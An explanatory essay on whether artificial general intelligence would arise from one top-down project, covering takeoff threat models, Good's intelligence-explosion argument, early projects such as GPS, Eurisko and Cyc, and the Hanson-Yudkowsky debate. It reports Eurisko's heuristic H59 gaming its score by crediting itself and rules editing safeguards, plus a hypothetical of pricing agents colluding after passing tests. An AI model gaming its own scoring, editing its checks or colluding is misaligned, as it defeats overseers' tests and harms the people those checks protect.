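# Whether artificial general intelligence would emerge from a single top-down design project

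## One design or many, one builder or many

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of that work. Definitions of AGI vary slightly. For example, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses "AGI" for a system that can perform any task humans can routinely perform, which seems to include physical work.

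Some forecasters expect a single organisation to build a single system from an overall plan, and expect that system to improve itself too quickly for the rest of the world to keep up. Others expect general intelligence to emerge from many small improvements, made by groups that copy, buy and borrow from one another. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question in a long series of blog posts in 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), but did not settle it.

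Much of the dispute concerns takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* explains how takeoff could work by supposing that Codex, an early coding assistant, did 1% of the work of making the next AI system. A better assistant might do 2%, 5%, or 50%. An AGI could by definition do all of it, and it would work faster than people and run in millions of copies. Each improved system would then help make the next, which is called recursive self-improvement. If this loop produces very rapid growth in capability, the result is called an intelligence explosion.

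Takeoffs differ in speed and in how many groups hold the new capability. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the usual terms combine them. Essayist Brian Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* describes a "hard" takeoff as one machine, or one group of machines, racing to superintelligence by itself, and a "soft" one as a more gradual change spread across society. Hanson's view fits neither description well. He rejects a local takeoff, in which one project pulls far ahead of everyone else, an idea opponents often call "foom". But in the debate he estimated that the economy would double about every month after the next great innovation, which would be extremely fast and still widely shared.

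### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion is older than the debate about who would own it. The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave it its standard form. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. From there the argument is short:

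1. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
2. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
3. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
4. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

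Good guessed that if engineers could build a machine with the intellect of an average person, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one, the starting point of the explosion, for about double the cost. He also addressed a worry from science fiction, that a machine might refuse to design its own replacement. It could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment, so the explosion could run through a chain of separate machines or through one machine that keeps growing.

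The weak point is the move from the second step to the third. A machine that designs better than any human can improve on human designs, but each generation may not improve on the last by enough to keep the process accelerating. Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that many people had questioned Good on this. One of Tomasik's objections is that it is usually easier to improve something far less intelligent than you than something as intelligent as you. A machine working on its own design would therefore have a harder job than human engineers have had so far.

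Tomasik also puts the argument into two equations. Let I(t) be the intelligence of AIs at time t. While people do the engineering at a constant level of ability c, dI/dt = c, and intelligence grows linearly. Once AIs do the engineering, progress depends on how intelligent they already are, so dI/dt = kI. This gives exponential growth, I(t) = Ae^(kt). Tomasik doesn't put much trust in this model. The problems may get harder as the systems improve, and slow exponential growth can trail behind fast linear growth for a long time.

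The same equation can describe one project or many, depending on what "I" measures. "I" could be the intelligence of one machine in one building, or of every AI in the world taken together.

Good's argument has the same gap. Its four steps don't depend on who the builders are or how many take part, although his phrase "the first ultraintelligent machine" easily suggests one laboratory with one very large computer. If ten companies reached the threshold in the same month, every step would hold for all ten. The steps would also hold for a community of groups that traded designs. Good did expect the price to be exceedingly high, which might suggest few builders, but his argument doesn't require that.

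He was more forthcoming about how the work would go, and it does not sound much like a master plan. He offered "no blueprint". He expected to find the right parameters, and even the right design philosophy, by successive approximation, with speculation, theory and experiment all playing a part. The machine would probably contain a very large artificial neural network and learn by positive and negative reinforcement, rather as a child does. (He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century.)

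In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined the first two machines being built in America and Russia. He thought they need not come into conflict, because they would presumably decide to connect themselves into a single machine. He also thought that once machines were linked closely enough, whether to call them one machine or several would be "a matter of definition". He wanted there to be only one eventually, under the control of the United Nations, because otherwise the machines might fight. He was describing a political goal, not predicting that one project would set off the intelligence explosion and leave everyone else behind.

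### Two assumptions, and a third

Getting from Good's argument to a single project with a single system takes at least two more assumptions.

The idea that artificial general intelligence would emerge from a single design project combines two assumptions. The first concerns architecture, the overall design of an AI system as distinct from the knowledge, data and detailed tuning that people put into it. General intelligence might come from one unified design, or from many parts that are each good at something different and together cover the whole range of mental work. The second assumption concerns organisation, or whether general intelligence comes from one project or several. Either kind of architecture could come from one project or several, so there are four combinations.

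| | One project | Many groups |
|---|---|---|
| One unified design | A secret program that improves itself inside one laboratory | One published method that many companies copy, each training its own system |
| Many combined parts | One company that runs many specialised systems and sends each task to the right one | An open network of agents with different owners, which pass work to one another |

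The secret program is the classic picture of a local takeoff. Its best-known version is the seed AI, a first system just capable enough to redesign itself into something much more capable. If the method is published, there is still one design, and it may be brilliant, but rivals can read the paper or hire the people who wrote it, so the discoverer has a head start rather than a monopoly.

The company with many specialised systems gets less attention, perhaps because it looks like ordinary business. Tomašev and colleagues mention deliberate modular projects like this but largely set them aside because, they argue, the developers could in principle build in safeguards as they go. They worry more about the open network, which might have general capability even though no single agent in it does. They call this patchwork AGI.

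Real cases will fit more than one of these categories. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the agents in a network may all be copies of a single base model, meaning a large trained neural network from which many products and agents are made. Such a system has many agents but one underlying design, and it may have hundreds of owners but one original builder. The distinction between one project and many is also unclear. Tomasik gives the example of Watson, the program that played *Jeopardy!*. By his rough count, it took 15 people about four years to build, but they used tools that millions of other people had developed. Whether something counts as one project is therefore always a matter of degree, and it makes more sense to ask how much of the progress a project depends on comes from inside it.

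Whether a design is top-down is a separate question from how many designs or builders there are. A top-down design starts from one overall plan of how the parts should produce intelligence. A single builder can work without such a plan, as when a company tries things and keeps what works without being able to fully explain why. Tomasik describes a government that takes control of AI research in the style of the Manhattan Project, the wartime atomic bomb programme, and keeps its advances secret. He expects that even those researchers would add abilities in small steps.

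Part of his reason is that a complete plan can be useless in practice. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, for example, is an optimal general intelligence on paper, but running it would take an astronomical amount of computation. Anyone who wanted to use it would need enormous hardware or approximations, and probably both. Developing those would take the sort of gradual work that the plan seemed to make unnecessary.

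A shared plan can have many builders, as when several companies agree on a standard beforehand and each build parts to fit it. A single working system can also arise without anyone planning it, as the human brain did.

The claim that AGI would emerge from a single top-down design project combines three claims, and people often use evidence for one to support the others. For example, if only a handful of companies can afford to train the most capable systems, that would be evidence that AGI will have few builders. But it would be very little evidence about whether those companies work from a theory of intelligence, or whether they are building one system or a collection.

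### What turns on the answer

One practical difference between gradual and sudden takeoffs is how much warning people would get, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains. In a gradual takeoff, people can see that something enormous is under way before the situation becomes desperate, so they can test AIs slightly below human level and bring in governments. In a sudden one, the conventional wisdom might still be that transformative AI was thirty years off, and researchers would need all the safety theory ready in advance because they couldn't learn by trial and error.

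Besides speed, the number of builders and the kind of design affect how much warning outsiders get. If one project works in secret, outsiders may get little warning even when its progress is slow. An open network's activity might be visible, but there would be no single system to test, and Tomašev and colleagues think that general capability might emerge there without a clear moment of arrival.

Fast growth can also turn an ordinary head start into an overwhelming advantage, even if the leader has no better method than the follower. Suppose two projects follow the same exponential path, with one three months ahead. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is ahead by a factor of about 1.4. If it doubles every week, the same three months amount to 13 doublings, and the leader is ahead by a factor of more than 8,000.

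This assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader, which is a big assumption. In the 2008 debate, Hanson listed factors that widen or narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest. The gap widens when design is "lumpy", meaning that quality depends on a few crucial choices, because whoever gets them right does far better. Information leaks narrow it, and so do shared standards, which make leaks easier to use. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added several factors, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. They agreed fairly well on which factors would determine the gap, but disagreed about how AI would score on them.

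Architecture also affects organisation most directly through lumpiness, the extent to which progress comes from a few large insights rather than many small ones. If general intelligence depends on one decisive insight, one project is more likely to get far ahead of the others, at least until the others learn of it.

Even a very large lead need not end in domination. Tomasik notes that only the United States had nuclear weapons for several years after 1945, and it did not use them to destroy the Soviet Union. He adds that AI should allow far more sophisticated surveillance and control than was possible in the 1940s, so a monopoly on superintelligence might be easier to keep.

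This affects where people who want AI to go well should put their effort. Tomasik reasons that if a few developers will control the outcome, it makes sense to try to influence them or the military and corporate leaders above them, but that governance and social institutions matter more if society at large will shape the technology. Astral Codex Ten reaches a similar view by considering takeoff speed. It argues that the slower the takeoff people expect, the more they should work on steering governments and companies, and the less on getting every technical detail right beforehand.

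Technical safety work also depends on the answer. Tomašev and colleagues write that most current methods assume a single powerful system, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. They consider these methods appropriate if AGI first appears as one agent from one institution, because that institution could test and correct the agent before release. With many interacting agents, they argue, the problem looks more like governing a system than giving one mind the right values.

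*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a paper on economies of AI agents, identifies the same gap in its own proposed design, because making each agent obey its constraints does not guarantee that the group behaves well once agents delegate tasks and combine their abilities. For example, two agents that set prices for rival shops might each pass every test alone, then collude once they can exchange messages.

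## Early attempts to plan general intelligence, 1950 to 2000

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) guessed that a program able to pass for an adult in typed conversation would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day and estimated that, at this rate, sixty people might write the whole program by hand in fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket", so he wanted a faster method.

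In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Alan Turing suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that the program could be short. He expected the education to take roughly as much work as a human child's.

In 1950, Turing proposed building a single system, a "child machine" that would be taught, but he planned it only loosely. He didn't expect the first one to be good, so the experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this to evolution, but noted that an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could choose a change likely to fix it. He left open whether to build in as little as possible or a complete system of logical inference, and he expected the teacher to know little about what went on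 inside the machine. He taught one small machine a few things by reward and punishment, but thought his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

Turing also compared minds to atomic piles. A neutron entering a small pile from outside causes a disturbance that dies away, while in a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing. He thought most human minds were "subcritical", meaning that an idea put into one produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical. The intelligence explosion that Good described fifteen years later would require something like a supercritical machine.

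Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw skipped the childhood. Wikipedia's *General Problem Solver* dates their program of that name, GPS for short, to 1957 and describes its purpose as universal problem solving. They separated the method, which was always the same, from the facts about a particular problem. The method was means-ends analysis:

1. Compare the present state with the goal and pick out a difference.
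2. Choose an operator (a permitted move) that tends to reduce that kind of difference.
3. If the operator doesn't fit the present state, set up a subgoal of reaching a state that it does fit.
4. Apply the operator and compare again.

A worked trace in *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* shows the program turning one logical formula into another. At one point it has to replace an "if" with an "or". It tries a rule but drops that subgoal, because making the formula fit the rule is no easier than the problem it is already working on. Another rule works. After one more swap, at the sixteenth goal, the two formulas are identical.

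GPS could use the same loop to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, and many other small formal problems. Its method was general, but it had almost no knowledge of particular problems, so for each new kind a person had to supply the states, the operators and the table matching operators to differences. The search also grew exponentially with the length of the solution. With ten possible moves at each step, there are ten billion possible ten-step sequences. Means-ends analysis reduces that number only if the differences are a good guide to the solution, and for most real problems nobody knew how to write down a guide that good.

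### Eurisko: rules that rewrite rules

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wanted a program that would guide itself. His first attempt, AM, finished in 1976, explored elementary mathematics using 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for proposing and judging new concepts. It started from set theory and reached arithmetic before it stopped producing useful results. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attributed this to AM's inability to discover new heuristics for the new fields it reached. Lenat tried to fix this problem in a later program, Eurisko.

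Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program designed to let heuristics operate on heuristics. The program stored each heuristic in the same format as any other concept, with named slots for its conditions, actions and record so far, plus a score for its worth. A rule that could edit a mathematical concept could therefore edit another rule, or itself.

In one run of Eurisko, a heuristic labelled H12 had built up a good record, and a second heuristic was to generalise any operator with a good record. A third generalised H12 by replacing AND with OR between the conditions in its test for possible relevance. The new version passed that test much more often but was truly relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One that survived was a rule never to replace AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions.

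Lenat took about six years to get even this far. In his early attempts, each heuristic consisted of two large blocks of code in the programming language Lisp, and edits to them nearly always produced rubbish. AM had avoided this problem because short pieces of Lisp happen to match mathematical ideas closely, so a small edit to one often gives another meaningful idea. Lenat got a similar effect for heuristics by dividing each one among dozens of specialised slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to three.

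Eurisko's best-known success was at a war game. Lenat entered the program in the 1981 national tournament of *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*, in which players design fleets of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Most opponents brought about 20 large ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured, and it won. It won again in 1982 under changed rules. The program had spent 1,300 hours of computing on simulated battles, but Lenat went through the results every morning, removed heuristics he thought bad and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%, and said that neither could have won alone. He also said that the program had mostly found loopholes in the rules, with little application to real ships.

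Eurisko had mixed results in other fields. It helped find some promising circuit designs. In mathematics, it considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours and produced 11 valuable new heuristics, but none was both powerful and specific to mathematics.

Eurisko's attempts to change its own workings are more relevant to an intelligence explosion, and they went badly. Lenat had made the program's main control loop editable so that Eurisko could improve it, but this "always resulted in bugs". One new heuristic, H59, rose almost to the maximum score by adding its name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule produced a valuable conjecture. Since the rules could edit any safeguard, Lenat eventually had to prevent them from changing a small part of the code.

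The 1983 paper is optimistic, but heuristics for finding heuristics eventually stopped producing useful results too. The extra level had prolonged Eurisko's progress without making it self-sustaining, so the program was still subcritical in Turing's terms. Lenat (1989), in *When Will Machines Learn?*, attributed this to Eurisko's lack of knowledge. He argued that people learn at the fringe of what they already know, and that Eurisko knew only a tiny fraction of what a six-year-old knows.

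This diagnosis, on which Lenat was about to spend the rest of his career, may be right, but the evidence for it was thin. Lenat never published the source code of either program. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to find out why it succeeded and failed. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, gives Lenat more credit for at least going back to explain the trouble, when most AI researchers of the time showed a handful of examples and moved on. Other explanations were also possible. For instance, the scoring was easy to game, and Lenat's daily pruning may have accounted for much of the success.

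### Cyc: enough knowledge to start reading

Cyc began in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium of American companies in Austin, Texas. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, traced two familiar weaknesses of expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules, to a shortage of general knowledge. These systems failed on problems outside their speciality, and they were slow to extend because a program that contains few facts has little to connect a new one to. With a large enough store of knowledge, a person could add something new by copying a similar item and editing it, and the program could eventually do some of the editing by analogy. For example, if it had a military rule about infiltrators and already treated medicine as a kind of warfare, it could propose a medical version of the rule and fill in most of the details.

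Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, argued that a program would need a great deal of common sense before it could learn from text. In the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence," "they" refers to the police, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", it refers to the demonstrators. According to Lenat, statistics about which words appear together couldn't resolve such cases, but a few facts about police and demonstrators made them trivial.

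Cyc's staff therefore had to type in common-sense knowledge too obvious for any encyclopedia, such as that you can usually see a person's nose but not their heart. They encoded it as statements of logic, from which other programs drew conclusions. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, thinks Aristotle and Leibniz would have recognised this approach. Once Cyc had enough of this knowledge, it was meant to start reading for itself, with people helping only with the hard parts. Later, when it ran out of things to read, it was meant to begin making discoveries.

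Lenat was unusually willing to give dates for Cyc's progress. In 1989 Cyc had about half a million entries, and he expected a tenfold increase by mid-1990 and another by the end of 1994, for a total of about 50 million. At roughly that point, he expected, letting Cyc learn from online texts would become more efficient than typing in more entries. When asked when machines would learn, he gave the tongue-in-cheek answer "September 1, 1994". In *CYC*, Lenat and Guha (1990) still argued that the project might conclude within five years.

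By 1995 the team had put in a person-century of work. Cyc contained about a million hand-written axioms covering 100,000 concepts, and Lenat had high hopes for language understanding and machine learning over the next ten years. This total is hard to compare with the earlier forecast because the team had changed how Cyc represented knowledge, and one general rule can replace a million specific ones. Lenat called the exact count a red herring. But the switch to reading hadn't happened, and the estimate of how much knowledge Cyc needed kept rising. In WIRED's *CYC-O*, an interviewer asked why the estimate had gone from one million rules to two million and then four, and was told that the team had "drastically underestimated how ambiguous humans are".

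The work moved to a new company, Cycorp, which puts spending over the first decade at $100 million and compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. Dozens of people worked on Cyc at a time. In 2009, at a symposium on learning by reading, its researchers were still presenting methods for acquiring rules. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016) describes a commercial partner using Cyc to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. This was a practical use, but far from general intelligence. In *Obituary for Cyc*, Liu (2025) estimates that the project eventually produced about 30 million assertions, took 2,000 person-years and cost $200 million, and judges it a failure.

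Language models have since learned to handle sentences like the one about the demonstrators by training on text, without a hand-built store of common sense. Lenat was therefore wrong that a machine needed such a store before it could learn by reading. His view that a general intelligence needs an enormous amount of knowledge was better supported, and Hanson later used Cyc to argue that content matters more than architecture.

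Cyc, too, was only partly a unified design. It had one organisation and one overall plan, but by 1989 its builders had given it two dozen specialised inference methods because they didn't trust a single general one. They later added several separate models of time. The top-down part was the planned sequence, in which people would enter knowledge by hand, then Cyc would learn by reading, and then by discovery.

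### Japan's Fifth Generation project

The companies behind MCC had pooled their money partly out of fear of Japan. In 1982 the Japanese Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, a ten-year programme to build a new kind of computer for AI. A new institute in Tokyo, ICOT, ran it under the computer scientist Kazuhiro Fuchi, with researchers on loan from the country's large electronics firms.

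The whole plan followed from the choice of logic programming, in which a person states facts and rules and the computer derives the answers. ICOT would design hardware that made logical inferences in parallel, build large knowledge bases on top of it, and use those to build systems that could translate, give expert advice and converse in ordinary language. The hardware target was between 100 million and a billion inferences a second, thousands of times what existing machines could do.

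ICOT built much of this stack. It started with a workstation, the Personal Sequential Inference machine, and then linked many of its processors together in the Multi-PSI. Finally, it developed five models of Parallel Inference Machine, the largest with 512 processors, and a language called KL1 to program them. The fastest model reached roughly the bottom of the target range. By the end of a follow-up programme in the mid-1990s, the government had spent a little under 57 billion yen, or several hundred million dollars.

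In 1992, ICOT officially concluded that it had met its goals. That's fair if the goal was a working parallel inference machine with software to run on it, and Fuchi argued that outsiders had inflated the project into a promise of humanlike AI. But the original plan had advertised conversation and translation, which the project didn't deliver. There wasn't much of a market for its technology either. Ordinary workstations had improved so quickly that special hardware for logic had lost most of its appeal. Few companies wanted to write programs in KL1, and the ministry eventually gave the software away.

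This was probably the most top-down of the projects, yet five manufacturers each made a different model of the final machine. Its disappointing result is evidence about committing a whole industry to one technical approach, but it provides very little evidence about what a single secretive laboratory could do.

### Minsky's society

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, doubted that there was a single principle to build on. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he proposed that a mind consists of many small agents, each too simple to count as intelligent, and that intelligence comes from how they are connected.

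His standard example is a child building a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder does little except switch on other agents, which start the tower, add blocks and determine when to stop. The agent that adds blocks relies on others to find a block, pick it up and put it in place, and these rely on agents for seeing, grasping and moving. No single agent contains the knowledge needed to build a tower, although Builder appears to when viewed from outside.

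Agents can also conflict. The child may have a Wrecker too, whose goal is to knock the tower down, and hunger or sleepiness may interrupt both. Minsky thought a mind needed ways to manage such conflicts. He also thought there was no master trick to discover ("The trick is that there is no trick"). In his view, a mind needed many methods and kinds of knowledge because each works only in some situations.

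If Minsky was right, someone looking for one elegant algorithm of thought is looking for something that doesn't exist. But his society is inside one head. It is a claim about architecture and not about who does the building, although the word "society" makes it easy to slide from one to the other. (Minsky admired Cyc, which was a single project.)

His proposal was also much less exposed to failure than the others, because it was a theory sketched over hundreds of short chapters and nobody built the full system to a deadline.

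### What the failures count against

The clearest lessons are about the particular designs. GPS showed that a general search method is of limited use without knowledge about the problem. Cyc showed that 30 million hand-entered assertions weren't enough to make a program learn like a person. Both results are informative because the builders tried their ideas seriously.

There is also a decent case against planning in detail before anyone knows how intelligence works. Cyc and the Fifth Generation project each relied on a crucial assumption that wasn't tested until years later. Cyc's builders couldn't find out whether a large knowledge base would start to learn by reading until they had built one, and when it didn't, they could always say that it wasn't large enough yet. Turing's procedure of teaching a machine, looking at the result and changing the machine would have exposed a bad assumption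 sooner. Lenat and his colleagues knew the general danger. They wrote in 1985 that working from a detailed specification had proved of little use in AI, and they rebuilt large parts of Cyc when something didn't work, but they kept the central assumption.

These attempts are weaker evidence that no single design could produce general intelligence. There were only a few, and they all assumed that people would write down the main ingredients of intelligence as explicit symbols and rules. If that assumption was the mistake, they all failed for the same reason and shouldn't count as independent evidence. The computers they used also had very little power by later standards. Eurisko, for example, ran for 1,300 hours on a personal Lisp machine. Nobody at the time could have distinguished a wrong design from a correct one that needed a million times more computing power.

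The comparison with distributed development is even weaker. Thousands of researchers in universities and companies spent the same decades sharing papers and improving one another's methods, and they hadn't built AGI by 2000 either. They produced many more useful programs than the planned projects did, but they also had far more people and mostly attempted easier tasks. Counting only the planned projects' failures would bias the comparison against top-down design.

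These projects also provide little evidence about whether one builder could pull far ahead, since none reached the point where its own output sped up its progress by much. Eurisko, the closest attempt, could rewrite its own rules, but its gains still faded, so self-modification alone isn't enough for an intelligence explosion. A program that started with far more knowledge might behave differently, and Lenat started Cyc because of that possibility.

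## The seed AI plan and the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate, 2000 to 2011

By September 1998 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky were arguing by email about the lessons of Lenat's Eurisko and Cyc projects. Hanson accepted Lenat's conclusion that researchers had found most of AI's big ideas and now had to collect many small pieces of knowledge. If progress came from half a dozen big insights, he wrote, you could put them on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good at programming AI as anyone else. Yudkowsky (1998) answered that the central idea of general relativity fits in two sentences and still takes years to understand. He thought Lenat had succeeded in Eurisko with one big insight, letting the program's rules improve its rules, and had then failed in Cyc with many small ones.

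Both men held roughly these positions for the next thirteen years, during which Yudkowsky tried to turn his into a plan for building an AI.

### From an open industry to a private team

Yudkowsky's first detailed plan, *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), relied on many contributors. He wanted a seed AI by 2010, preferably by 2005, because he feared that nanotechnology weapons might otherwise destroy humanity first. He thought a true mind was too complex for any one project with a realistic budget, so volunteers would write the core architecture as open-source software, as with the Linux operating system. Companies would use the result to make programming cheaper, their profits would attract more developers, and many of the improvements would be added to the shared code. A non-profit institute would then pay for the final seed AI project and run it on rented supercomputers.

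Yudkowsky began quite close to the view he later opposed. In his early view, a whole industry would supply the parts, but one project would complete the AI.

He soon made the open-source industry a fallback. In July 2000 he helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and according to a note added to the plan, a private research team would now design the seed AI. He believed that he understood the problem better and that it might take fewer resources than he had thought.

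A year later, someone on a mailing list suggested writing a high-level specification, dividing it into modules and handing them out. Yudkowsky (2001) replied that coding a mind would need "continuous creativity and deep understanding from everyone on the team", and that the problem would grow as they worked on it. He said a part-time volunteer could take on a clearly defined piece, but only as a member of the closed project. This argument is reasonable if nobody can tell in advance what each piece has to do, but much weaker if researchers can test pieces separately and agree on which ones work.

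### A mind in five layers

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, described the mind he wanted to build. He blamed much of AI's past failure on "physics envy", the search for one simple principle behind all of intelligence. In his view, a mind is more like a body, whose organs do different jobs for one another, and losing one of them, such as the heart, can make the whole body fail.

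That sounds like Minsky's society of agents, but Yudkowsky wanted the parts planned together from the start. Evolution can add a part only if it is useful immediately, he argued, whereas a human designer can change several parts at once so that they work together later. His design had five layers, each resting on the one below:

1. **Code** is what programmers write directly, and it plays the role that neurons play in a brain.
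2. **Sensory modalities**, such as vision, pick out stable features like edges and motion. Programmers can build much of this layer by hand.
3. **Concepts** are patterns that the mind abstracts from experience and can apply to new images. Someone who has the concept "red" can picture red grass.
4. **Thoughts** are arrangements of concepts, rather like sentences, which the mind builds for one occasion.
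5. **Deliberation** is a sequence of thoughts that explains, predicts, plans or designs something.

Yudkowsky's main example is a triangular light bulb. When he tried to picture one, he saw a glass pyramid with rounded edges. He inferred that his mind had taken the shape from "triangular" and ignored its other features, made the flat triangle three-dimensional because bulbs are three-dimensional, and then smoothed the edges because sharp glass cuts people. This took him less than a second. A program that stores "light bulb" as a label linked only to other labels has nothing to build such an image from.

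He thought programs like Cyc made this mistake. Suppose engineers who didn't know how addition works tried to build a calculator by listing the answers. For pairs of 32-bit numbers, they would need about eighteen billion billion entries. They might conclude they needed more staff to type in sums, when they needed to understand the arithmetic underneath.

The paper gives reasons for wanting each layer but doesn't explain how to build most of them. Yudkowsky admitted that his account was descriptive rather than constructive, and he reported no working system. Later critics sometimes overestimate his attachment to it. Yudkowsky (2006) still thought it a decent hypothesis about human intelligence but had changed many of his opinions, and on his website he called everything he had produced up to 2002 "completely obsolete". Only his account of self-improvement carried over into the debate with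 Hanson.

### How the seed would rewrite itself

Yudkowsky defined a seed AI as one designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. Building one didn't avoid the hard problem of general intelligence, because the programmers first had to build a complete mind, however feeble. Only a system with some intelligence could use it to improve its own design.

He expected the system's understanding of its own code to pass through four stages:

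1. It speeds up code without changing the method, as an ordinary optimising compiler does.
2. It grasps what a piece of code is for, and can swap one method for another that does the same job.
3. It invents new methods and tests them against simple measures, such as how quickly it retrieves a useful concept.
4. It connects an overall idea of intelligence to its own source code, and can add a new process that makes the whole system more intelligent.

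An AI that could invent methods might not invent good ones, and Yudkowsky expected the programmers to do most of the useful work for a long time. He expected the AI to eventually contribute the same kind of improvements, then match the programmers, and then perhaps continue without them.

Yudkowsky distinguished weak from strong self-improvement. Human culture improves itself weakly, because new knowledge makes further knowledge easier to get, but the brains doing the work stay roughly the same. In strong self-improvement, the improver changes too. He had written this as an equation in his 1998 email, y′ = P(y), in which the rate of progress depends on the intelligence y already reached.

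The equation is compatible with almost any outcome. If P(y) = ky^a, growth is exponential when a = 1, as in Tomasik's model. When a is greater than 1, intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time, which at least means that the model has broken down. When a is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. Growth can also stop if P falls to zero. Yudkowsky knew this, and said he would bet everything he owned that a real AI would not follow the equation. He used it to argue that past growth, under roughly constant brains, was a bad guide to future growth. In 2002 he compared the process to a ladder on which each rung has to reveal enough new improvements to reach the next. He wrote that nobody knew where on the ladder this would start to work without human help.

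Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking a small team would be enough mostly follow from this picture. The programmers would write the lower layers, but the AI would form its own concepts from experience, so nobody would have to type in common sense. The AI might also have a sense organ for code, which would let it perceive programs directly. He compared human programmers to blind painters who place one dot at a time, and thought that an AI with this sense could surpass them at programming before it reached human-level general intelligence.

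Most of these savings arrive only after the team has built a working general mind, which Yudkowsky himself called a heroic feat. The plan explains fairly well why a few people might be able to finish the job, but it contains much less about how they would build the feeble first version. The institute never built that version. Notes on its plans published by Open Philanthropy (2011) show that Yudkowsky was still hoping to make the contacts needed to assemble a team "down the line".

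### UberTool and the case of Douglas Engelbart

Hanson began the 2008 exchange with an imaginary company called UberTool. It has found a set of tools that help improve one another, and it plans to spend millions improving them in rapid rounds. It sells a few minor patents but keeps everything important secret. When its costs are low enough, it emerges and takes over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

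Hanson pointed out that tools that improve other tools are common, but the bursts of progress they cause usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history had a large and lasting effect on the growth of the world economy.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to help people solve problems better, including the problem of making better computer tools. Engelbart's team built a working system and in 1968 showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and shared editing, years before most people had heard of them. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Engelbart had never talked of taking over the world, but Hanson thought Engelbart's team had about as good a head start as UberTool could hope for, and it still hadn't become radically productive.

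Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. He doubted that traveling through time to see a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop left out the brain, which was doing nearly all the difficult work. A mouse makes it easier to edit a document but does very little to help the brain think of the next invention. An AI that improved its own thinking would also improve what produces the inventions. I think this answers Engelbart's case, but it also narrows Yudkowsky's prediction, because a takeoff of this kind can't start until the AI does much of the inventing itself.

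### Economic history or chimpanzees

Each man thought the other was looking at the wrong precedents. Hanson looked at economic growth. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting, every 1,000 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. He forecast that the next economy would double about every month, assuming another jump of similar size. But neither farming nor industry had left one small group in charge of everything. Hanson thought winners had become less dominant over time. The first form of life seems to have wiped out every rival, whereas farmers and industrialists could copy one another because information leaked more easily and more people used common standards.

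Yudkowsky thought farming was too small an innovation to be a useful comparison. His precedents were the origin of life and the arrival of human brains. Humans and chimpanzees share a recent ancestor and much of their brain design, yet humans live all over the planet and chimpanzees survive only where humans let them. He had already argued that many weaker minds can't always make up for one stronger one, since one person has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees even though six people have an advantage over one person.

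Yudkowsky also argued that better brain designs had apparently not become much harder to find, even for a blind process. Natural selection had worked on the ancestors of humans with roughly steady force, and it hadn't needed vastly more time for the last steps than for earlier ones. If an AI used its improvements to find further ones, he expected the process either to fizzle out or to run away, because a smooth climb would require diminishing returns of just the right strength. He expected a runaway to take weeks or hours, not years or decades.

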